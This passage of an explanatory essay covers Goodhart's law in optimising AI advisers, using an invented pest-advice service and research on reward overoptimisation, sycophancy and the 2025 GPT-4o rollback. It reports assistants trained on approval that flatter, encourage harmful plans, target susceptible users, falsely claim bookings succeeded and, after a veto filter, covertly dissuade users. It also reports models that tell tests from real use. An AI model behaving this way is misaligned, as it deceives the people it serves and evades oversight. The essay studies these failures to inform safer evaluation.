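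Suppose the invented pest service has 20 versions of its assistant and knows exactly how much engagement each one produces. It scores them in standard deviations, so an average version scores zero and a version scoring 1 beats about 84 per cent of versions. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 will score 1.87 on average. Suppose also that engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with the share of pest problems resolved. When two quantities follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, the expected score on one is the correlation times the score on the other:

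expected outcome of the winner = 0.3 × 1.87 ≈ 0.56

If one standard deviation is two percentage points of problems resolved, the team can expect the winner to resolve about 1.1 points more than an average version. Choosing by problems resolved would have gained an expected 3.7 points. The winner also has about a 28 per cent chance of resolving fewer problems than an average version. Testing 39 versions instead of 20 would raise the expected gain only from 0.56 to 0.65 standard deviations.

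Measuring engagement better would not remove this shortfall, but the team can predict it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. A team that knows how closely engagement correlates with outcomes can discount the top score, and selecting by engagement still improves outcomes somewhat on average.

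### Extremal: a correlation of 0.84 that reverses

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system into conditions unlike those in which the team observed the relationship between usage and outcomes. A slightly warmer tone might encourage farmers to describe their problem fully, while a very warm one might add so many compliments that they miss the dose. A strong correlation in past data offers little protection against this, as a simple model shows.

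Let q be the quality of the advice and f the amount of flattery, both measured from the current version:

engagement = q + 2f

outcome = q − f

Suppose that a unit of quality adds one to both engagement and the outcome, while a unit of flattery adds two to engagement and subtracts one from the outcome. Suppose also that quality and flattery varied independently among past versions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2 respectively.

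To find the correlation, the team needs the covariance, which measures how far engagement and the outcome move together. Quality contributes 1² = 1, because it moves both the same way. Flattery contributes −2 × 0.2² = −0.08, because it moves them in opposite directions. The covariance is therefore 0.92. The variance of engagement is 1 + 4 × 0.04 = 1.16 and that of the outcome is 1 + 0.04 = 1.04, so:

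correlation = 0.92 / √(1.16 × 1.04) ≈ 0.84

Engagement looks like a good proxy here because nobody had tried much flattery, so nearly all the differences in engagement came from quality.

Now suppose the team trains the assistant to maximise engagement, and training can change flattery as easily as quality. The constraint q² + f² = c² represents this, with c as the total amount of change. Flattery earns twice as much engagement per unit, so the best mix has twice as much of it: f = 2q. Putting that into the constraint gives 5q² = c², so q is about 0.447c and f about 0.894c. The results are:

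engagement = 0.447c + 2 × 0.894c ≈ 2.24c

outcome = 0.447c − 0.894c ≈ −0.45c

Improving quality alone by c would have raised both engagement and the benefit to farmers by c. Maximising engagement more than doubles the apparent gain but leaves farmers worse off than before training. The loss grows with c, so further training makes it larger.

The old correlation of 0.84 was accurate for the old versions. Picking the most engaging of 20 more versions like them would improve the outcome by about 1.6 standard deviations (0.84 × 1.87). In this model, optimising engagement starts to harm the outcome once training can change flattery by more than about 0.71 times as much as it can change quality. The team could have found this danger by testing some very flattering versions. If flattery had varied as much as quality among the tested versions, the correlation would have been about −0.32.

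Meta had a similar experience with its AI characters. Nie and colleagues report that their models for predicting thumbs-up and continued chatting agreed closely with their main reward model, and that their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, the release that disappointed real users.

### Causal and adversarial: reminders, dealers and bonuses

In causal Goodhart, the team's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, if returning farmers have healthier crops only because they are wealthier, sending everyone a weekly reminder will bring more farmers back without saving any crops. Similarly, FarmerChat's follow-up buttons made its count of follow-up questions a weaker sign of interest. The team can address this problem by running an experiment that raises the measure in the way it intends to, then checking the outcome.

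Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. A pesticide dealer who learns that the service favours highly rated answers could have friends give a thumbs-up to every answer that names the dealer's brand. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "cobra effects" in this category, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. If the pest service paid its field staff a bonus for each returning farmer, some staff would ask farmers to send a message every morning. An experiment run before the bonus existed could not reveal this, because staff had no reason to do it yet.

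### How far the true score rises before it falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the effect changed as optimisation increased. Because human judgments would have been too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They optimised an assistant against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of n answers, and checked the results with the gold model.

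The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. For picking the best of n answers, a simple formula fitted the curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the assistant would normally produce. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When the best of n answers is picked, that divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it, so the peak comes at d = α/2β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, picking the best of 6 answers gains about 0.75, the best of 147 gains the maximum of 1, and the best of 22,000 gains 0.75 again. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

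Gao and colleagues proposed the first formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons made over-optimisation less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Because few users leave ratings, a small service may have too little feedback to train a reward model.

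A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one Meta used when training on hearts, had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops tracking the true score at extreme values. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the true score, selecting harder on the proxy keeps raising the true score, but by less than the proxy suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that pushing the measure further can be useless or actively harmful, depending on how common very large errors are. An advisory system is therefore much safer to optimise if the worst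 answer its measure overrates is slightly wordy than if that answer recommends ten times the correct dose.

The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, but later work has found the same rise and fall in newer systems, including ones trained without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the divergence from the starting model, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

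√(the smaller of log M and K)

They tested how the formula depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a much larger gold model and values of M from 600 to 300,000. The formula fitted closely even when about a third of the labels were wrong. Extra data helps surprisingly little, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. Letting the assistant move further than the data supports risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to picking the best of a set of random draws using noisy comparisons, which is essentially what the pest service did with its 20 versions.

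Both experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between people's labels and what they want. For an adviser, this second gap may be larger. If farmers' ratings follow q + 2f, a million more ratings will make the reward model predict q + 2f more accurately, but the outcome will still be −0.45c.

### When the assistant changes its users

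Advice also affects users' habits and beliefs, so engagement can rise because users have become more dependent. Suppose farmers who used to inspect their crops themselves begin asking the pest service before every decision. Return visits would go up, and an A/B test would correctly attribute the rise to the new version. The farmers might even say they prefer the new version, having lost confidence in their own judgment.

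Some experimental evidence of such changes comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), in which people talked to AI systems that sought a relationship with them to varying degrees. Relationship-seeking versions raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 percentage points (95% interval 3.20 to 8.46). The effect peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking. People who felt more distress at being separated from the AI also intended to seek more companionship. This correlation would fit a self-reinforcing cycle of demand but does not establish one, and people may not act on their intentions.

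Even defining the right target is hard when preferences can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets out a mathematical framework for the problem and shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI system for influencing people in ways they may not want. It compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. For example, judging the pest service by farmers' original preferences would penalise it for teaching them to want less pesticide, but using their new preferences would reward it for making them dependent.

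Training a system for immediate approval rather than months of future use may reduce its incentive to reshape people's habits, but it gives more weight to what pleases them today. A team can at least ask new users how they make decisions and what help they want, then ask again later. If a farmer initially wanted to learn to identify pests but now sends the system a photo of every leaf, the extra sessions are a bad sign.

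### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when developers train an assistant directly on users' approval. They simulated the users, because exposing real people to a manipulative adviser would raise ethical problems. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that had been trained to be safe. In each round, it talked to users played by another language model, which also rated its replies. The researchers then trained the assistant to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones.

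Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In therapy-like chats, the assistant began to encourage violence, theft and drug use when users wanted approval for them. When users were unsure about trying something harmful for the first time, it left out the bad consequences. It agreed with extreme political views. When the booking software failed in a way the user could not see, the assistant learned to say the booking had gone through.

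The simulated users in these runs all rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, so for the therapy setting Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible and described the rest as independent people who gave better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them from background information and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the background information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

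Two per cent of the pest service's 20,000 farmers would be 400 people. If staff read 100 randomly chosen conversations from different farmers, they would have about a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing none of the 400. If they saw one or two, they might well dismiss those cases as isolated mistakes. A phone survey with a margin of error of 8.6 points could not detect the harm in the average.

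The researchers tried two kinds of remedy:

- They mixed general safety examples into every round. Even when these made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.
- They had GPT-4o-mini, a different model, veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best everywhere.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The veto model was worse at recognising this subtler behaviour. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed most of the obviously harmful examples, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

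Standard tests would have made the models look safer than they were. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples to the training improved some models' scores without making them much less harmful. Reading the model's written reasoning did not solve the problem either, because it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Tests on the conversations used in training are more likely to expose targeted behaviour, because those conversations contain the cues that trigger it.

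The experiments cannot show how common the problem is among real users. Williams and colleagues concede that one setting was unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. They found similar behaviour in larger Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and programming questions.

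### Competing for an audience

An organisation may feel it has to optimise for approval because its rivals do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this pressure in sales, elections and social media. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote pairs of messages about real products, candidates or news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who explained their thoughts and chose the message they preferred. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one method, on the audience's explanations too.

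The table shows results for the method that used comments. A win rate of 50 per cent means an even contest. Another language model checked for the harms.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
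| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

For example, the trained model's sales pitch for a watch case advertised a "soft and flexible silicone material", but the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou found such problems even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful.

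The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 per 1,024. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter on the same task. Two of the headline comparisons in the abstract also pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another. For instance, the abstract quotes Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation.

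Many of the individual changes are small enough to be due to chance. If each model wrote one message for each of the 1,024 test items, only the two social media changes in the table exceed the usual margin of error, and they go in opposite directions. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, since harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Competition for approval can make models less honest, but the experiment does not show that a given gain in approval brings a fixed loss of honesty.

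El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, and they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). The trained model's gains in persuasion therefore carried over to people. Nobody bought anything, so the check does not show whether misleading pitches led to worse purchases.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) suggests that competition can produce dishonesty without such training. The study covered 13 recent models running rival vending-machine businesses in a simulation. The models were told to run the business profitably, and their instructions did not mention deception. Of the 2,583 emails between them, 12.6 per cent contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. The odds of such an email were 1.58 times higher when a business was low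 on stock. Better-performing models were no more or less likely to send one.

Dishonesty is not always an advantage, though. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), models competed by choosing internet memes to promote, some of them harmful, and ethical agents finished higher overall. But agents whose harmful content was removed kept making harmful choices at a high rate in the following rounds.

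Selection can make AI agents less accurate even when nobody tells them what is rewarded. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes agents that adapted in a market where one version of the payment rule depended on how much text they used. Nobody told them the rule or gave them feedback, but they came to use less text and became less accurate. A company that keeps whichever version of its adviser is cheapest to run could likewise end up with worse advice without deciding to accept it.

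### What simulated users can prove

A simulation can prove that a training method can find and exploit a weakness if some users have it. It can also show that a remedy fails. If a veto filter misses manipulation in a simple simulation, a team should not rely on it with real people. But a remedy that works on simulated users may still fail on real ones, and a simulation cannot show how many real users have the weakness or how much harm they would suffer.

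Simulated users differ from people in ways that matter for advice. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and gave higher ratings than people did. When the AI agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas real people pushed back. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for another group of people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

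Language models also misjudge what engages people. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) examined 1.17 million answers from three online platforms. When researchers asked models to write more engaging answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Real engagement was more closely associated with emotion and expressive language. Compared with real customers, a simulated audience might therefore overrate invented details, such as the silicone watch case, and underrate emotional replies.

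Before training on ratings, the pest service could still usefully simulate 98 farmers who reward correct doses and two who reward agreement with whatever dose they themselves suggest, then train a test copy of the assistant on their feedback. If the copy starts agreeing with those two farmers about dangerous doses, the service should change the reward before any real farmer sees the result.

### When a proxy is safe enough

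Teams cannot wait for final outcomes before every change, so they have to optimise proxies to some extent. This is reasonably safe when the optimisation pressure is weak, experiments have shown that raising the proxy improves the outcome, and there are few ways to raise the proxy without helping users.

Using return visits to choose between three versions that agronomists have approved optimises the measure only weakly, because the agronomists have already limited how much flattery or vagueness the versions can contain. Training on millions of predicted ratings removes that limit. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests that the distance the assistant is allowed to move from its starting point should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their result assumes that the feedback reflects the true goal, so a service that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings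 should keep the assistant well within that distance.

An experiment supports using a measure as a proxy only for the kind of change it tested. If clearer instructions raise both return visits and the share of pest problems resolved, the team has evidence for making instructions clearer, but not for adding reminders or compliments that raise return visits by the same amount. The link between return visits and resolved problems may also change as the assistant becomes less like the versions tested, so a large gain in return visits is a reason to check again how many problems are resolved.

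Staff can look for ways to game a measure by trying to raise it themselves without improving the advice. For thumbs-up ratings, they would think of praise, agreement and false confidence within minutes. A photo of healthy new leaves three weeks after treatment is much harder to obtain without solving the problem, so the service can optimise for it more strongly. But the assistant could still raise its success rate by discouraging farmers with difficult infestations from asking for treatment, much as the booking assistant talked users out of booking. The success rate should therefore include every farmer who reported a pest, even those who never sent a photo.

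## The GPT-4o update and why users approve of worse advice

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it caused the assistant to flatter users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI had tried the update before launch on a small group of users, who liked it.

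### Training, testing and launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its updates on a weighted mixture of reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changes to memory.

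Each of these changes had looked beneficial individually, but changes can be harmless one at a time and harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while each of two new signals gives the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. With a weight of 0.75 on the main reward and 0.25 on one new signal, the honest reply wins:

honest = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575

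flattering = 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5

Adding the second signal at the same weight cuts the main reward's weight to 0.5, and the flattering reply now scores higher, 0.6 to 0.55. A team that tested each signal separately would have approved both. Real training is more complicated, and some of OpenAI's changes did not involve rewards.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The A/B tests tracked thumbs ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, so the tests were not fully independent evidence for the update. A model that had learned to earn high ratings through flattery would do well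 in both training and testing.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, some were more worried about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. If the employees are right, staff had identified the sycophancy before launch.

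OpenAI went with favourable numbers over its testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The choice was understandable, because testers can dislike a change of style that helps users, and it is hard to weigh a feeling that something is off against a measured rise in users returning each day.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained in public about the flattery. On Sunday night OpenAI tried to reduce it by changing the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

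The complaints and the A/B results could both be accurate. An A/B test averages over everyone in it, while the complaints came from the most vocal users. People may also tire of compliments they liked at first. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the rollback, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

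### The missing test

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the process. Its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Such a test can take little effort. The invented pest service could write 200 questions in which a farmer proposes a wrong dose, then count how often the assistant agrees. If the current version agrees 10 times and the new one 30 times, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Staff who felt that the new version was too agreeable could then weigh this measurement against the A/B result, without waiting a month to see what happened to farmers' crops.

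After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. The company said it would let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

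In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should reduce the influence of compliments that soon become annoying, but it protects less against bad advice that people never recognise as bad, because they may stay satisfied with it for years.

### How much OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI published its explanation a week after the launch and was more certain of some parts than others.

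| Claim | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | OpenAI states it as fact |
| Some testers had doubts, and no launch test tracked sycophancy | OpenAI states it as fact |
| Several changes combined to cause the sycophancy | OpenAI's "early assessment" |
| The changes weakened the main reward, which had restrained sycophancy | OpenAI believes it |
| Thumbs ratings amplified the shift | OpenAI calls it likely |
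| Memory makes sycophancy worse | OpenAI saw it in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect |
| Training gave too much weight to chats that users liked | Internal teams concluded it, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |

The most direct way to check the role of thumbs ratings would be to retrain the model without that reward, keep everything else the same, and compare how sycophantic the two versions are. OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison. Its explanation is still plausible, especially since Meta independently found that training on thumbs ratings led its models to flatter users.

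### Head-to-head choices and earlier warnings

OpenAI was training GPT-4o on users' preferences before it added the thumbs reward. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that OpenAI showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that a shift towards users' one-click feedback, and away from evaluations by professionals, helped make the model sycophantic and significantly raised the number of daily ChatGPT users. Yet early versions trained heavily on users' choices had shown little improvement on tests of science or reasoning, and some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. This suggests that the training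 improved how the answers felt to read more than it improved their content.

The rollback therefore removed only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to a March version that staff called GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the company did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

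The pest service can miss this kind of drift if it compares each version only with the one before it. Suppose every update makes the assistant agree with wrong doses 3 percentage points more often. With a margin of error of 6 points, no single update would look clearly worse, but after five updates the rate would be 15 points higher. The service could catch the rise by comparing each new version with the same early version on the same questions.

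### A popular model that was hard to retire

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It praised users less and challenged delusional beliefs more often. Some users found it cold, and after a backlash OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The Decoder reports that a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm. It also reports that one man credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide. These cases are serious enough to justify investigation, but they cannot show how often the model helped or harmed people, because nobody knows what would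 have happened without it.

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Distress may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but either way heavy use is poor evidence that people are benefiting.

### What Claude users approved of

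Anthropic found a similar gap between approval and good advice in conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment", which it defines as having inaccurate beliefs, or making judgements or taking actions that conflict with one's values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For moderate and severe cases, it also looked for evidence that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

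| Type | What happens in the conversation | Severe potential | Evidence of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

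In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of elaborate conspiracies. In others, it wrote complete messages to romantic partners, which users appeared to send with few or no changes. Users usually asked for this help and rarely objected to it.

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Staff would have to read about 3,900 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Concentrating on personal topics would help, because about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some type of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of conversations on software.

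The exact rates are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones. The researchers say their results give a broad picture and should not be treated as precise estimates.

The analysis of approval used a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three types of disempowerment and consistent across topics.

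Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or judgements in ways that conflicted with their own values. For example, some people sent a message Claude had written and then told it, "it wasn't me". But the researchers often identified these cases by looking for regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a bad rating, so part of the fall comes from how they selected the cases.

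Approval stayed above average among people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, even though some had ended relationships or lost money. Most of them still held the beliefs. A service that trained on their ratings would learn to give more of the same advice, and collecting the ratings later would help only if the users had discovered the mistake by then.

The study cannot show that the risky replies were the reason people approved of these conversations, because it had no ratings of other replies to the same messages.

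### Would a better reward model prevent it?

Developers seldom train an assistant on raw thumbs ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model based on choices between answers. They wanted to see whether this model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would discourage disempowering replies.

They first had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead to disempowering replies, for example by ending with a user asking what to do. They kept the 360 that most reliably produced such replies from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering.

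The researchers had the preference model pick the best reply from increasingly large sets, and compared its choices with those of two artificial judges. Whenever possible, one judge avoided disempowering replies and the other chose them. Suppose 60 per cent of replies are disempowering. With eight replies to choose from, the first judge would pick a disempowering one only if all eight were, or about 1.7 per cent of the time (0.6⁸). A preference model that was indifferent to disempowerment would still pick one 60 per cent of the time.

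Using the real preference model to choose from more replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. This is better than raw approval ratings would suggest, but developers would not remove the problem by optimising harder for this model's scores.

The result applies to artificial prompts chosen to be difficult, and the definition of a disempowering reply is debatable. When a user asks Claude for a moral judgement, the definition counts a direct answer as disempowering, but not a refusal or a question about the user's own values. Yet a clear yes would be more helpful to some people who ask whether they were wrong.

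### Advice that sides with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the experimental evidence that the Claude study lacks. The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do.

One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster an average of 51 per cent of the time on 2,000 posts where readers had decided against the poster. They endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions described in another set of statements, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. When users asked for general advice, the models endorsed their actions 48 per cent more often than people did.

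The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, because it is very close to the average of 51, 47 and 48. The human figure for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers chose only posts where readers had condemned the behaviour.

In two of the three experiments that followed, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of an AI system for eight rounds. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, while the other version disapproved of those actions.

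The table shows how the sycophantic version changed people's answers in the third experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
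| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

If this had been an A/B test of a relationship adviser, the sycophantic version would have scored higher on ratings, trust and intended return visits. The team would have noticed a problem only if it had also asked people whether they intended to apologise or change their behaviour. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, where people's belief that they were in the right rose by 2.07 and 1.55 points. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent of people who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

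Making the assistant sound less warm would probably not solve this. In one experiment, whether the replies had a friendly or neutral tone made no detectable difference to how strongly people believed they were right or wanted to make amends. In another, telling people that the advice came from an AI system instead of a person lowered their trust in it but did not make it less influential.

Asking users whether the advice was fair would not help much either. Participants often described the sycophantic versions as "objective" or "fair", and people who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more by its agreement. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A service could check for this by reading the transcripts.

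The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral version, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some participants in the third experiment may also have been right about their own conflicts, in which case they were not wrong to be less willing to apologise. All the participants lived in the United States, and the study measured their intentions, not whether they later made peace or used the AI system again.

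### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Developers' own tests suggest that newer models are less sycophantic. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy in February 2026, so its successors up to that point had scored lower. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across generations of Claude but has not disappeared. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic called the model's sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6.

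Sonnet 5 also gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. An assistant that disagreed with everyone would score well on a test that counts only how often it agrees with mistaken users. The pest service should therefore add 200 questions in which farmers propose the correct dose, and check that the assistant still confirms it.

Good scores may also overstate how well models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real conversations, although this had only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

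Long conversations are another weak point. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over many messages. The same month, OpenAI added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Anthropic says its safeguards mainly check individual exchanges and may miss problems that build up over time.

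In the conversations that Claude users rated, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even though Anthropic reports that its models were becoming less sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, but they offer two possible explanations. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or they may have had fewer basic errors to complain about as the models improved, so that risky conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Anthropic argues that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because users also hand over decisions they could make themselves.

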